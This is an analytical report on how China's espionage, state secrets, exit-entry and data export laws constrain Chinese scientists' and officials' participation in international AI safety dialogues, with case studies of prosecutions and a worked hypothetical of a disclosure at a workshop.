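# China's security controls on foreign contact and their effect on AI safety exchanges

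## Foreign contact as a security matter in China, and how AI safety dialogues work

Since 2023 the Chinese government has widened its law on espionage and tightened its rules on which data and technology may leave the country. According to press reports, it has also begun to require leading AI researchers and executives to get permission before each trip abroad. In the same years, scientists, retired officers and diplomats from China and other countries have been holding AI safety dialogues, which are official or unofficial international meetings about the risks of advanced AI and how to reduce them.

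Chinese participants matter to these meetings because Chinese companies build some of the most capable models in the world. In summer 2026, Chinese start-ups made significant progress in closing the gap on American leaders, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A dialogue held without the people who train those models or the officials who regulate them has little influence on what Chinese laboratories do. It is harder to tell whether the controls are keeping these people away, and which ones, than the number of new rules suggests.

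### How contact became a security matter

Securitization is political scientists' term for the process of turning an issue into a matter of security. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they kept the traditional link between security and survival but studied how actors come to present an issue as a matter of life and death. E-International Relations adds that if an audience accepts the claim, leaders can break normal rules and take emergency measures. In the Chinese case, the issue is ordinary contact with foreigners, and the exceptional measures are controls such as requiring permission to travel.

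The theory fits China imperfectly. Most of China's controls are statutes and standing regulations that officials and employers apply routinely, without anyone first declaring an emergency. Some later scholars dropped the sharp line between normal and exceptional politics, and their looser version of the theory describes China better.

The doctrine behind the controls dates from 15 April 2014, when Xi addressed the first meeting of the Communist Party's new National Security Commission. His speech, *A Holistic View of National Security* (Xi, 2014), called for a security system covering eleven areas: political, homeland, military, economic, cultural, social, science and technology, information, ecological, resource and nuclear security. English-language writers often translate the doctrine's name as "comprehensive national security". A machine-learning paper, or a conference talk about one,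 now falls under at least two of the eleven areas.

Xi described development and security as conditions of each other and asked for attention to "the common security of the world", a phrase that a Chinese scientist could quote in favour of attending a safety dialogue. He did not tell anyone to avoid foreigners, but the doctrine now lets an official raise a security question about almost any exchange, and somebody then has to answer it.

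Article 2 of the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) requires all counter-espionage work to follow the doctrine. The statute, usually called the Counter-Espionage Law, dates from 2014, and the legislature revised it in April 2023. The same article calls for combining the work of specialists with "the mass line", the Party's term for enlisting ordinary people. In The China Project's *Should you be frightened by China's revision to the anti-espionage law?*, Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, said that in practice the law could make foreign contacts a liability for people in sensitive fields. His examples in 2023 were law and journalism. If press reports from 2026 are right, AI has since become another such field.

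### Who controls contact

Several offices have a say in whether a Chinese scientist may meet a foreign one. The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, has the widest powers. Under the Counter-Espionage Law, its organs lead counterespionage work, and the ministry can temporarily bar a citizen from leaving China if it thinks the person might harm national security once abroad.

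The National Immigration Administration runs the border and mostly carries out other bodies' decisions. It can refuse exit on its own authority in a few cases, such as when an application contains false statements. Otherwise, the deciding body notifies it under both the Counter-Espionage Law and Order No. 841, the State Council's exit and entry regulation, in force since 15 September 2026. According to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), border officers then tell the traveller what the notice instructs them to. The officer who turns a researcher back at the airport may therefore neither have made the decision nor know the reason for it.

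The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology publish the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. Under Order No. 841, the Ministry of Commerce can also bar citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, oversees data sent abroad. Its main category is "important data", which is information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. This data needs a security assessment before anyone sends it abroad.

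The role of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is less clear. Bloomberg's journalists asked it about the travel approvals when reporting *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, published in The Straits Times, but got no reply. Their sources referred only to "government agencies" and "relevant authorities", so the public does not know which office grants permission. The ministry has a plausible formal role because, under a Ministry of State Security regulation of April 2021, each industry's regulator supervises precautions against espionage in its sector and helps draw up a list of "key units", organisations with extra duties.

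An English text of that regulation, Northwestern Polytechnical University's *Ministry of State Security Announces Order No. 1 of 2021* (2021), is the best guide to the controller that a scientist meets most often, the employer. Every organisation in China must train its staff against espionage and report suspicious circumstances. A key unit must also:

- vet people before they take up classified work, and have them sign a letter of commitment;
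- have its classified and foreign-facing staff report national security matters to it;
- brief staff before they go abroad, manage them while they are there and interview them when they return.

State security organs choose the key units by criteria that include secrecy level, industry and "foreign involvement", so dealings with foreigners can by themselves bring an organisation under the stricter regime. State security organs inform each unit in writing, but the regulation does not require the list to be published, so outsiders cannot readily tell whether a given AI company is on it. Being listed matters less for universities and research institutes, because separate articles require state security organs and the education and science authorities to strengthen briefings and return interviews for students, teachers and researchers who go abroad on exchanges.

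Some employers went further than the regulation's text. An employee at a central state-owned company told Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper, that the firm had tightened its procedures for travelling staff since 2019. Defense Mirror's *China Singles Out U.S., U.K., Canada, Australia, NZ in New Anti-espionage Regulation* quotes the employee more fully, saying that staff travelling to those five countries had to report their agendas and their meetings with foreigners, and get approval from a direct superior before headquarters reviewed the application. Despite the headline, the regulation names no country, and the special treatment of those five was one company's practice, as described by one anonymous employee.

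If an employer neglects its security precautions, state security can order it to correct them, call in its managers and suggest that other authorities discipline those managers. But a dean who refuses a trip that would have been harmless faces no penalty. These incentives can produce a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful contact because they fear punishment or cannot tell what is allowed.

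### The three tracks

Diplomats classify dialogues by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, and Track 2 talks are between private experts only. Track 1.5 talks are unofficial, but some government officials join the private experts. *Topics for track IIs* (2024) is a brief by Guest and Williams on what Americans and Chinese can safely discuss about advanced AI. They expect most of their analysis of Track 2 to apply to Track 1.5 as well.

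In May 2024, American and Chinese envoys met in Geneva for their governments' first official dialogue on AI, while experts from the two countries held a Track 2 meeting in Thailand. Participants in the Thailand meeting described their work in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. They were private participants, but the American team had ties to the government. One member was Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and the team met with Pentagon officials before it left. Another participant, who stayed anonymous, thought that AI would probably not have reached the agenda of the November 2023 Biden–Xi summit without earlier Track 2 meetings. This participant was judging the value of their own work, but their explanation that former officials go home and brief old colleagues is believable.

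### What a dialogue needs from its members

The Thai group dealt mainly with military AI, but its experience helps identify four things that any safety dialogue needs from its participants.

Participants in AI safety dialogues have to be present at more than one meeting. Shanahan recalled that the two sides misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until both had written down their definitions; where the Americans wrote "system", the Chinese text might have "platform". Resolving these differences took repeated meetings. Requiring permission for every trip therefore does some harm even if permission is usually granted, because organisers cannot count on the same person returning.

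Members also need freedom to speak. Shanahan sees the purpose of Track 2 as candour between countries whose officials may not be able to speak openly. Members can be candid even if their own governments learn what was said. The anonymous American assumed that somebody at every meeting was collecting information about the US side, and welcomed it, because a report through intelligence channels would reach Beijing faster. So a security officer can interview a Chinese scholar who has returned home without ruining the dialogue, and the interview may even help get its message to the government. But the dialogue suffers if the scholar, expecting the interview, states only the official position in the meeting.

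The dialogues also depend on technical knowledge. According to the same participant, the Chinese side preferred to begin with broad principles, and the Americans used exercises to move the discussion to practice. In one exercise, a weapon kills a pilot from the other country, and its owners blame the algorithm. The group soon saw that in a tense moment neither side would believe this claim unless the owners had already done extensive work on safety standards and transparency. People who do not know how developers test a system can make little progress on this problem.

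Finally, members need material to share, and security officials in any country can have good reason to object to sharing it. Guest and Williams distinguish two dangers. Proliferation is the spread of knowledge about how to build systems with offensive or dual-use (civilian and military) abilities. Unintended capabilities disclosure means revealing, against a government's wishes, how advanced its country's systems are. Safety research can cause either. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes the model easier to steer, which makes it less dangerous but also more useful to a rival.

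They recommend choosing topics carefully. Members can compare how they assess risks before releasing a model, look for "red lines" that no developer should cross, or discuss methods for detecting when a system behaves abnormally. This addresses much of the worry about what people say in the scheduled discussions. It does not address the worry that scientists are easier targets for foreign spies when they are abroad. Guest and Williams explicitly leave that worry aside, but China's pre-departure briefings address it directly. Because of it, a scientist may not be allowed to travel even if the agenda is harmless.

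A control can damage any one of the four and leave the others intact. For example, if every invited scientist came but none said anything new, the attendance list would not show the problem.

### Who comes from China

Academics and think-tank scholars are natural participants in Track 2 dialogues. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, for example, has held a dialogue on AI with the Brookings Institution in Washington. Beijing has for years restricted the travel of prominent university researchers, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Scholars can explain Chinese policy and published science, but many of them will not know what a company has found in testing an unreleased model.

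Staff at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, have the technical knowledge that a safety dialogue most needs. Some engineers at private firms already had to report their travel plans, though they did not necessarily need approval. Bloomberg's sources say the authorities now require selected people to get approval to travel, and choose them by their importance to the country rather than by rank or employer alone. If so, the requirement most affects the people with that knowledge. It may not be the only reason they are absent from dialogues, however. Guest and Williams, writing two years before Bloomberg's report, already knew of fewer warnings about catastrophic AI risk from the heads of Chinese companies than from the heads of American ones.

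Officials are in a different position from engineers because they travel on state business and speak on the state's instructions. They are likely to lack freedom to speak and, unless they bring advisers, technical knowledge. Tighter control of technology has not stopped their meetings. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* noted that talks with Washington on AI safety were making progress when the government published its draft export restrictions on AI in October 2026. A month later, The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that officials expected to hold a dialogue on AI safety around a summit in Shenzhen. Counting officials and engineers together would hide the difference in their positions.

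### The main measures, 2023 to 2026

Entries that begin with a news organisation's name rest on press reports; the others are published measures or drafts.

- 26 April 2023: the legislature revises the Counter-Espionage Law, in force from 1 July.
- 1 September 2023: Chongqing applies the first province-level counter-espionage rules, according to Chinascope's *China's First Province-Level Anti-Espionage Regulations*.
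- 22 March 2024: the Cyberspace Administration issues new rules on sending data abroad.
- 1 May 2024: the revised State Secrets Law takes effect.
- 1 January 2025: the State Council's regulation on network data security takes effect.
- 2025: *The Wall Street Journal* reports official advice to leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States.
- May 2026: Bloomberg reports travel approvals for leading AI staff at private firms.
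- 22 July 2026: the State Council issues Order No. 841, which Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) makes public on 31 July.
- September 2026: Bloomberg, in The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), reports approvals for some spouses and children.
- 16 October 2026: two ministries publish draft export controls on 23 AI technologies; CNews' *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий* (2026) reports that an interim duty to register some transfers applies at once.

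### Five kinds of evidence

Published legal texts are the strongest evidence. They show whom an authority may stop and on what grounds, but not how often it uses that power. Press reports describe controls that no published rule sets out, so it matters how many independent sources support them. The articles in *The Straits Times* and *The Business Times* on travel approvals, for instance, both come from Bloomberg and count as one source.

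Attendance records of safety meetings can show whether Chinese participants stopped coming after a given measure, and from which of the three groups, but not why. Surveys, interviews and publication data provide better evidence of the reasons. The question there is whether scientists avoid foreign contact because of Chinese controls or American ones, since US restrictions could produce the same decline. The narrower question for accounts of government talks, which mostly come from the governments themselves or people close to them, is whether the officials who met had anyone with them who knew how the models work.

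## What the espionage and secrecy laws forbid, and who has been prosecuted

Two statutes carry the heaviest penalties for telling a foreigner something prohibited, and a scientist at a safety dialogue could in principle break either with a single remark. The Counter-Espionage Law mainly concerns whom a person deals with and what they exchange. The State Secrets Law, which the legislature revised in February 2024, covers information that the state has classified.

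### How the definition of espionage grew

Wu Yuliang, who chaired the legislature's committee on supervision and justice, introduced the draft revision of the Counter-Espionage Law on 30 August 2022. In his speech, printed in the legislature's gazette, he named three main problems with the 2014 law: its concept of espionage was unclear, its system of precautions was incomplete, and it gave officers too few powers. At the draft's third reading in April 2023, another committee repeated the last two complaints but described the definition of espionage as too narrow rather than unclear.

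Article 4 of the revised law mostly adds terms to the definition of espionage, which addresses the complaint that it was too narrow more than the complaint that it was unclear.

| Subject | 2014 law (Article 38) | 2023 law (Article 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Information that people may not steal or illegally provide to foreigners | State secrets and intelligence | The same, plus "any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests" |
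| Ties to a spy organisation | Joining it or accepting its tasks | The same, plus "surrendering" to it, which in Chinese is closer to offering it one's services |
| Cyberattacks by or with a spy organisation | Not listed | Attacks on state bodies, organisations that handle secrets, and key information infrastructure |
| Spying on a third country | Not listed | Covered if it takes place in China or makes use of Chinese citizens, and endangers China's security |
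| Catch-all | "Other espionage activities" | Unchanged |

The change in the first row matters most to scientists. The committee described it as a moderate widening, and Mondaq's *Data Protection And Cybersecurity Alert* (2023) noted that the law mentioned the illegal provision of data for the first time. State security previously had to show that the material was a state secret or intelligence, but under the new wording an unclassified document can be enough if it relates to national security. Since Xi's security doctrine covers science and technology, many technical documents could qualify.

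The clause applies only to someone who steals, spies out, buys or illegally provides the material, so it does not cover a lawful exchange of papers. A foreign party must also be involved. This can be an ordinary university rather than a spy organisation, but a Chinese participant must act in collusion with it, at its instigation or with its funding. The funding has to be for the forbidden act, so a travel grant from a dialogue's organisers would not meet this condition by itself.

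Item 1 of Article 4, on working with spy organisations, covers only activity that endangers national security. Item 3, which contains the added words, has no such condition. The official English version may make item 3 look slightly wider than it is, because it covers material related to national security "or" interests, while the Chinese text has "and".

The law's reach also depends on who counts as a spy. The State Council's 2017 implementing rules for the 2014 law define a spy organisation's agent as someone who acts on the instructions, commission or funding of the organisation or its members to endanger China's security. Under the rules, the state security ministry confirms which organisations and agents qualify. The rules also treat foreign organisations' branches in China and foreign citizens living there as foreign. Holding a dialogue in Beijing instead of Geneva therefore does not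 take the Chinese members' conversations outside the law.

### What employers must do and what officers may do

The employer's duties came mostly from the ministry's 2021 regulation, and the revision wrote them into statute. Article 12 makes every organisation responsible for its own precautions. Articles 17 to 20 add duties for key units, including isolating places where they keep secrets, protecting their networks to a technical standard, and checking on former staff who are still in a confidentiality period. If an employer's neglect has harmful consequences, Article 56 allows state security to issue a warning or circulate a notice of criticism.

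Chongqing's counter-espionage rules of July 2023 add local pressure by making precautions against espionage part of the assessment of government performance. They also require the education and science departments, among other bodies, to cooperate. Universities there therefore answer to officials who are appraised partly on this work.

The powers of state security officers are in Chapter III, and they differ in what an officer needs before using them:

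- Article 24 lets officers check identity papers and put questions to people. They may look through the belongings of someone whose identity is unclear or whom they suspect of espionage.
- Article 25 lets them inspect the electronic devices and software of "relevant individuals or organizations", with approval from the head of a state security organ at city level or above.
- Article 26 lets them read and take documents and data, with the same approval and only as far as the assignment requires.
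- Article 27 lets them summon a person who has violated the law and question him for up to eight hours, or up to 24 in complex cases where he may face detention or a criminal charge.
- Article 32 obliges people to give truthful information when officers investigate espionage, and they may not refuse.

Surprisingly, Article 25 lets an officer inspect a traveller's laptop with only a superior's approval and an assignment to which the traveller is relevant, whereas inspecting a bag requires some doubt about the person. For a researcher returning from a workshop, the laptop reveals more than the bag. It may also hold messages from foreign colleagues who never expected an intelligence service to read them.

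Legislators added some restraints during the drafting. The gazette records that some members of the legislature and some local authorities wanted a better balance between counter-espionage work and private rights. In response, the committee reviewing the draft specified who must approve certain measures and limited several powers to officers on a lawful assignment. Article 31 requires two officers for most measures and video recording of important searches. These rules govern how an officer carries out an inspection, but they do little for a person who wants to avoid becoming "relevant".

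### The penalties

For espionage that does not amount to a crime, Article 54 of the law provides a warning or up to 15 days' detention, with a fine of up to 50,000 yuan, or more if the person made a large profit. An organisation can ordinarily be fined up to 500,000 yuan. State security can also advise the relevant regulator to suspend the organisation's business or cancel its licence, which for an AI company would be much worse than the fine. Someone who knowingly helps a spy faces the same penalties as the spy. A person who disputes a penalty can apply for a review within 60 days and then go to court.

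Article 66 lets the ministry order a foreigner who breaks the law to leave China, and a deported person may not return for ten years. The article makes the ministry's decision final, so no court reviews it.

Article 53 refers espionage that is a crime to the Criminal Law, which has two relevant offences. Under Article 110 of that law, joining a spy organisation or accepting its tasks carries ten years to life in prison, or three to ten years in less serious cases. Article 111 punishes stealing, spying out, buying or illegally providing state secrets or intelligence for people abroad. The ordinary sentence is five to ten years, but minor cases carry less and the gravest carry up to life.

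Article 111 does not mention "other" documents and data. On paper, a scientist who illegally passes on an unclassified document related to national security has committed a minor offence with a maximum of 15 days' detention, unless a court decides that the contents were intelligence. Courts have long defined intelligence broadly. In 2001 the Supreme People's Court interpreted it as matters that bear on national security and interests and are not yet public, or that the rules say should not become public. That definition covers nearly everything the 2023 revision added, and the intelligence offence carries a heavier sentence.

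The added words therefore changed less than they seem to. They made it easier for state security to open a case and impose a short detention, but passing on unclassified information could already bring a long sentence.

### State secrets, work secrets and the staff who handle them

A state secret is a matter that concerns national security and interests, that an authority has classified by a legal procedure, and that is restricted to a limited group for a limited time. Article 13 of the National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) lists seven kinds. The fifth is secrets "concerning science and technology". The list has not changed since 2010.

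Information becomes a state secret through a formal classification procedure, so a private company cannot make its own test results state secrets just by keeping them confidential. Article 17 gives the power to classify to central and provincial bodies, some city-level bodies, and organisations that they authorise. An organisation that handles material classified by another body must apply the same level of classification. The secrecy department, alone or with other central bodies, sets the detailed scope of what is secret, but it has to publish that scope only "within a relevant range". A scientist outside that range may be unable to check whether a subject is covered.

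The revision also contains measures against excessive secrecy. Organisations must now review their secrets every year, and Article 58 allows sanctions for classifying what should not be secret, if the consequences are serious, as well as for failing to classify what should be. Information at the lowest level of classification can still be kept secret for up to ten years, which is a very long time for information about an AI model.

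Staff who work in posts with access to secrets have the heaviest duties. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) sets the new articles beside the old ones, and it shows how many of the duties are old:

- Employers must vet these staff, train them and have them sign a pledge. The 2010 law already required all of this.
- They need approval before they leave the country, and the authorities must refuse it if they think the trip would endanger national security or seriously damage national interests. This too dates from the 2010 text.
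- After leaving the post they enter a confidentiality period. The old law restricted which jobs they could take during it, and Article 46 now restricts travel abroad as well. Their duty to keep the secrets continues after the period ends.
- Article 43 now provides for compensation if secrecy rules restrict their lawful rights.

An implementing regulation, in force since 1 September 2024, sets out how to manage such staff before, during and after their time in the post, according to China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024).

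The State Secrets Law required people in posts with access to state secrets to get approval for travel long before anyone reported such a requirement for AI researchers at private firms. The law would explain those reports only if the researchers held such posts. Some may, for instance if their company does classified work for the government, but most engineers who train commercial models would not obviously qualify.

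The most discussed new provision is Article 64, on work secrets. These are matters that an organisation produces or obtains in carrying out its functions, that are not state secrets, and that would have "certain adverse effects" if they leaked. Organisations must protect them under separate rules. Under the October 2023 draft, a matter counted as a work secret only if its leak would hinder the organisation's normal work or harm national security or the public interest, and the organisation had to formally designate it as one. Legislators dropped these requirements from the final text, so it is unclear who or what has to suffer the adverse effects.

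Geotechnopolit's *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* traces the idea of work secrets to the Civil Servant Law of 2005, which forbids officials to disclose them, and compares it with the American category of controlled unclassified information. It argues that Article 64 of the revised law is addressed to government bodies and their staff, and that legislators kept it general to avoid constraining whoever wrote the detailed rules.

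That is mostly right, but the term the analyst takes to mean government bodies is broader. Article 7 uses it for state organs and for other organisations that handle state secrets, so it covers companies with classified contracts but not other companies. It plainly covers officials and government researchers, the people most likely to attend a Track 1.5 meeting.

### One conversation under both laws

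Suppose an engineer at a Chinese company attends a workshop in Singapore. At dinner she tells two foreign colleagues that her company's next model, which is not yet public, can break into computer systems without human help, and that her team has not found a reliable way to stop it. She gives them no files, but she wants them to check their own models for the same ability.

If an authority has classified the result, the law clearly forbids her to share it over dinner. Article 29 of the State Secrets Law forbids people to touch on state secrets in private contacts and communications, Article 57 provides for sanctions, and Article 62 provides for liability under the Criminal Law. None of these articles exempts her because of her good intentions. Article 37 allows an organisation to provide secrets to foreigners under state rules, so her employer might have obtained permission, but she could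 not authorise the disclosure herself.

She may not know whether the result is classified. The law requires organisations to mark documents that contain state secrets, but her team may have found the result last week and written nothing formal about it. If a case follows, under Article 53 the national or a provincial secrecy department determines whether the matter was a state secret. The statute is unclear on whether that department may only confirm an earlier classification or may also recognise a secret that nobody had classified. The Supreme People's Court partly resolved this uncertainty against defendants in 2001, when it said that courts can convict someone for passing unmarked material abroad if the person knew or should have known that it bore on national security.

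Even if the result is not a state secret, it could be a work secret if the company had reported it to a regulator, because Article 64 covers what an organisation obtains as well as what it produces. The regulator's staff would then have to keep it confidential. It is doubtful that the engineer would have to, unless her company handles state secrets and counts as one of the organisations in Article 7.

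That leaves Article 4 of the Counter-Espionage Law, where each part of item 3 raises its own difficulty.

She has passed on no document, so her spoken remark fits the added words ("document, data, material or article") poorly and "intelligence" much better. The Counter-Espionage Law does not define "intelligence", but an unpublished fact about a powerful hacking tool could well qualify under the court's 2001 definition.

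The offence also requires that she provided it *illegally*. If the result is neither classified nor subject to some other rule, it is hard to say which law she broke by mentioning it. A prosecutor might point to her employer's trade secrets, because illegally providing trade secrets to foreign organisations or people has been a separate offence under the Criminal Law since 2021. If the company had approved the disclosure, this part of the case would probably fail.

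The law does not define collusion or instigation. Two colleagues who only listen to a researcher's warning do not seem to be colluding with anyone. But if one of them had e-mailed her before the meeting to ask what her team was finding, and she had prepared an answer, an officer could read that e-mail as either collusion or instigation.

Her position is worse if one of the listeners works for a body that the ministry regards as a spy organisation. Item 1 then applies, and item 2 might too if she had agreed to find something out. She may have no way of knowing who the listener works for. Article 54 requires that a *helper* know about the espionage, but Article 4 does not state a similar requirement for the person who deals with the spy organisation. She would have to rely on the general rule in criminal law that a crime requires intent.

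Neither the State Secrets Law nor the Counter-Espionage Law has an exception for safety warnings, and an individual has no obvious way to get a ruling in advance. Article 25 of the State Secrets Law allows the secrecy departments to settle doubts about classification, but it is written for organisations. The Counter-Espionage Law has no equivalent.

A careful lawyer would probably tell the engineer that she had a fair defence for sharing an unclassified result but should not have shared it. She would have been much safer describing how her team tests for the ability, using published methods, without saying what the tests found. This separation of methods from results is close to the division of topics that Guest and Williams recommend for other reasons. But safety dialogues are most useful for sharing news such as a dangerous result in an unreleased model, which is also the kind of news the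 law makes most risky to share.

### The dispute over vagueness

Japan's foreign ministry warns travellers that nobody can tell which organisations and people count as spy organisations and agents, or which acts count as espionage, and that the authorities may interpret the law in opaque and unpredictable ways. When the revision appeared, Hogan Lovells' *China amends the Anti-Espionage Law* (2023) similarly noted that the legislature had left key terms undefined while giving the authorities wider discretion. In a legal commentary, Backer (2023) called the provisions "often ambiguous" but added that regulations and administrative practice add detail to them.

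Chinese officials have replied mainly by pointing to how the law is used. In October 2023 the Ministry of State Security issued rebuttals on four consecutive days. According to Global Times' *National security authorities refute speculations that China's Counter-Espionage Law poses data security risks* (2023), the ministry said the law was aimed at "a very small number of illegal and criminal acts". A bilingual defence of the revision, published in Hong Kong in February 2024, claimed that the revision had won "universal respect and support" abroad, except from some external forces afraid of exposure. Japan's published warning refutes the claim of universal support.

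The ministry's point about numbers is more serious, but even if very few people are ever charged, a scientist still can't tell which conversations might get her charged. The rate of prosecution may even be low because people in her position have stopped talking.

Lawyers and analysts who compared the texts offer a better defence. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* found that most changes to the State Secrets Law modernised it and would not much alter how a business dealt with it, although the firm too thought work secrets were poorly defined. Geotechnopolit agreed and observed that Chinese legislators habitually write general provisions and leave the detail to later rules. The analyst also noted that the secrecy department had held its powers to question people and preserve evidence under a regulation since 2014. Baker McKenzie's *China further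 enhances state secrets protection* expected some of the classification measures to make the scope of state secrets more certain.

A comparison of the old and new articles largely supports them. The ban on discussing state secrets privately, the travel approval for staff with access, and the catch-all of "other espionage activities" all predate the 2023 revision, so contact with foreigners already carried legal risk before then.

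The espionage law's vagueness is older than the critics suppose, which is not much comfort. The legislature's committee chair had called the concept of espionage unclear in 2022, and the revision left "intelligence", "collusion" and "national security" undefined while adding a new, wider category. The lawyers were also mostly advising businesses, which can hire counsel and set up a procedure for reviewing documents, whereas a scientist answering a question over dinner can do neither.

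### Prosecutions and detentions

Dong Yuyu's case is the most relevant to people who take part in dialogues. Dong was a senior columnist at *Guangming Daily*, a Party newspaper, and had met foreign diplomats and journalists for many years. State security officers detained him in Beijing on 21 February 2022 while he had lunch with a Japanese diplomat. They also held the diplomat for several hours, and Japan protested. On 29 November 2024 a Beijing court convicted Dong of espionage and sentenced him to seven years in prison. A higher court rejected his appeal in November 2025.

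Most of what is public about the judgment comes from his family. According to their statement, the court named the Japanese diplomats he had met, including a former ambassador, as agents of an "espionage organisation", meaning the Japanese embassy. The family and press-freedom groups maintain that these were ordinary professional meetings. Outsiders cannot check the evidence because the trial was closed to the public.

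If the family's account is accurate, the court treated the Japanese embassy as a spy organisation and its accredited diplomats as agents, which settles one of the questions that the law's text leaves open. Many Track 1.5 dialogues include officials, and even private members may have government ties, like the Americans in Thailand who had met Pentagon staff before they travelled. A Chinese participant cannot rule out that a court would later treat such people as agents too.

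Dong was arrested more than a year before the 2023 revision took effect, so the revision played no part in his arrest. His seven-year sentence falls within the range that the Criminal Law sets for less serious cases of espionage.

Chinese academics who work in Japan have been detained on visits home. Yuan Keqin, a specialist in East Asian politics at Hokkaido University of Education, disappeared in Changchun in May 2019 after travelling there for a family funeral. In March 2020 China's foreign ministry confirmed that state security was holding him on suspicion of espionage and said he had confessed. Japanese media reported in early 2024 that a court had sentenced him to six years. The foreign ministry did not explain what he had allegedly passed on or to whom.

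Even less was public about two later cases. Fan Yuntao of Asia University in Tokyo lost contact with his university after going to Shanghai in February 2023, and Hu Shiyun of Kobe Gakuin University lost contact with his after travelling to China that summer. Their absence became public in Japan only in the spring of 2024. The Chinese authorities had announced no charge against either man by then, so these cases can't be counted as prosecutions. Even so, a year without news may discourage colleagues from accepting invitations to China as much as a conviction would.

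Chinese state media prefer to publicise very different cases. In April 2024 the Chinese edition of Global Times described an operation against rice seed theft, in which state security investigated nearly a hundred people and took action against 11 companies in 2022 and 2023. The main figure, a former general manager surnamed Zhu, had sold five parent strains of rice at inflated prices to a company that a foreign intelligence service had set up in China. He had told associates that selling seed abroad was illegal and could lead to prison.

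Zhu sold protected material and knew that it was a crime, so few people, in China or elsewhere, would call this application of the law vague. The newspaper's report also describes in detail what Zhu did, which the public has never been told about Yuan. The case is some evidence for the ministry's claim that it pursues real theft, but a newspaper that chooses which cases to describe will choose the clear ones.

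None of these cases arose from an AI safety dialogue. Dong's comes closest because it was based on repeated conversations with foreign officials. But he was a journalist and they were serving diplomats, whereas most members of a Track 2 meeting are academics. The rice case concerns research material, but it involved a sale. A scientist estimating her own risk has only a few convictions from other fields and very little published reasoning to go on.

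### The ministry's public warnings

The Ministry of State Security used to say almost nothing in public. On 1 August 2023, a month after the revised law took effect, it opened an account on WeChat, China's main messaging service, and called on the whole of society to join in counter-espionage. It has since used the account to describe cases. Two of the first involved people who had gone abroad to study.

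One, surnamed Zeng, worked for a defence-industry group that had sent him to Italy. The ministry says an official at the American embassy in Rome befriended him over dinners, outings and trips to the opera, and later offered him money and help moving his family to the United States in return for military information. The other, surnamed Hao, was studying in Japan. The ministry says an American embassy official there took her to meals, gave her presents and offered to pay for help with a paper, and that she later joined a Chinese government ministry at the Americans' request. When the ministry publicised the cases in August 2023, it had taken coercive measures against Zeng, and Hao was still under investigation.

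Both stories end with recruitment by the CIA, and neither person was simply attending a conference. But scholars are likely to remember how the stories begin, with shared meals, a friendly foreigner with an official job and a request for help with a paper. All three are common in academic life, and a Track 2 dialogue depends on the first two. The ministry did not tell scholars to refuse such contacts, but it also did not explain how to recognise the harmless ones. A dean who has read the posts has one more reason to ask whether a trip is necessary.

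## What the data and technology export rules allow researchers to share

A dean who approves a trip must still decide, under two sets of rules, what the scientist may take along or send afterwards. The data rules, under the Cyberspace Administration, cover records about people and about matters related to national security. The technology rules, under the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology, cover know-how.

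The data rules posed little risk to the engineer who warned two foreign colleagues over dinner in Singapore, because the Data Security Law defines data as a record of information and she gave them no record. She would need to check those rules before emailing them her test logs. The technology export rules are harder to rule out, because people can transfer know-how in conversation.

### How the data rules developed

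The Data Security Law, in force since 1 September 2021, grades data by the harm a leak could do. Most data is ordinary. The higher grades are "important data" and a small top grade, "core data", which bears on matters such as national security and the lifelines of the economy. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 1 November 2021, an organisation that sends personal information abroad must tell the people concerned, get their separate consent if consent is its legal basis, and assess the effect on them. It must also use one of three main routes: the government's security assessment, a standard contract with the recipient, or certification by an approved body.

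The security assessment requirement took effect on 1 September 2022. An institution first assesses its own transfer, then files an application through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. The national office normally has 45 working days to decide after it accepts the case, but can take longer in complicated cases. Its officials consider the purpose of the transfer, the amount and sensitivity of the data, the recipient's safeguards and the law of the recipient's country.

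On 22 March 2024, regulators issued new provisions that relaxed these rules. According to CMS's *China relaxes Cross-Border Data Transfer Rules with New Provisions*, they did so because of the burden on companies and China's wish to attract foreign investment. The table compares the thresholds in the 2023 measures on standard contracts with those in the new provisions (English text in Hao, 2024, *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*). It applies to organisations that do not run critical information infrastructure, such as power grids.

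| What the organisation sends abroad | Before 22 March 2024 | Since 22 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensitive personal information on fewer than 100,000 people | Contract or certification | No procedure |
| The same, on 100,000 to 1 million people | Security assessment | Contract or certification |
| The same, on 1 million people or more | Security assessment | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information on fewer than 10,000 people | Contract or certification | Contract or certification |
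| The same, on 10,000 people or more | Security assessment | Security assessment |
| Important data, in any amount | Security assessment | Security assessment |

Organisations also now count only what they have sent since 1 January of the current year, rather than of the previous year. Before the change, an organisation that held data on a million people needed an assessment to send any personal information.

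Under the academic exemption in Article 3 of the provisions, data that an organisation collects or produces in "academic cooperation" may go abroad without any of the three procedures if it contains no personal information and no important data. This gives researchers less than it appears to, because such data did not need a procedure before either. Scientists can still cite the article when a legal office is nervous about sharing data.

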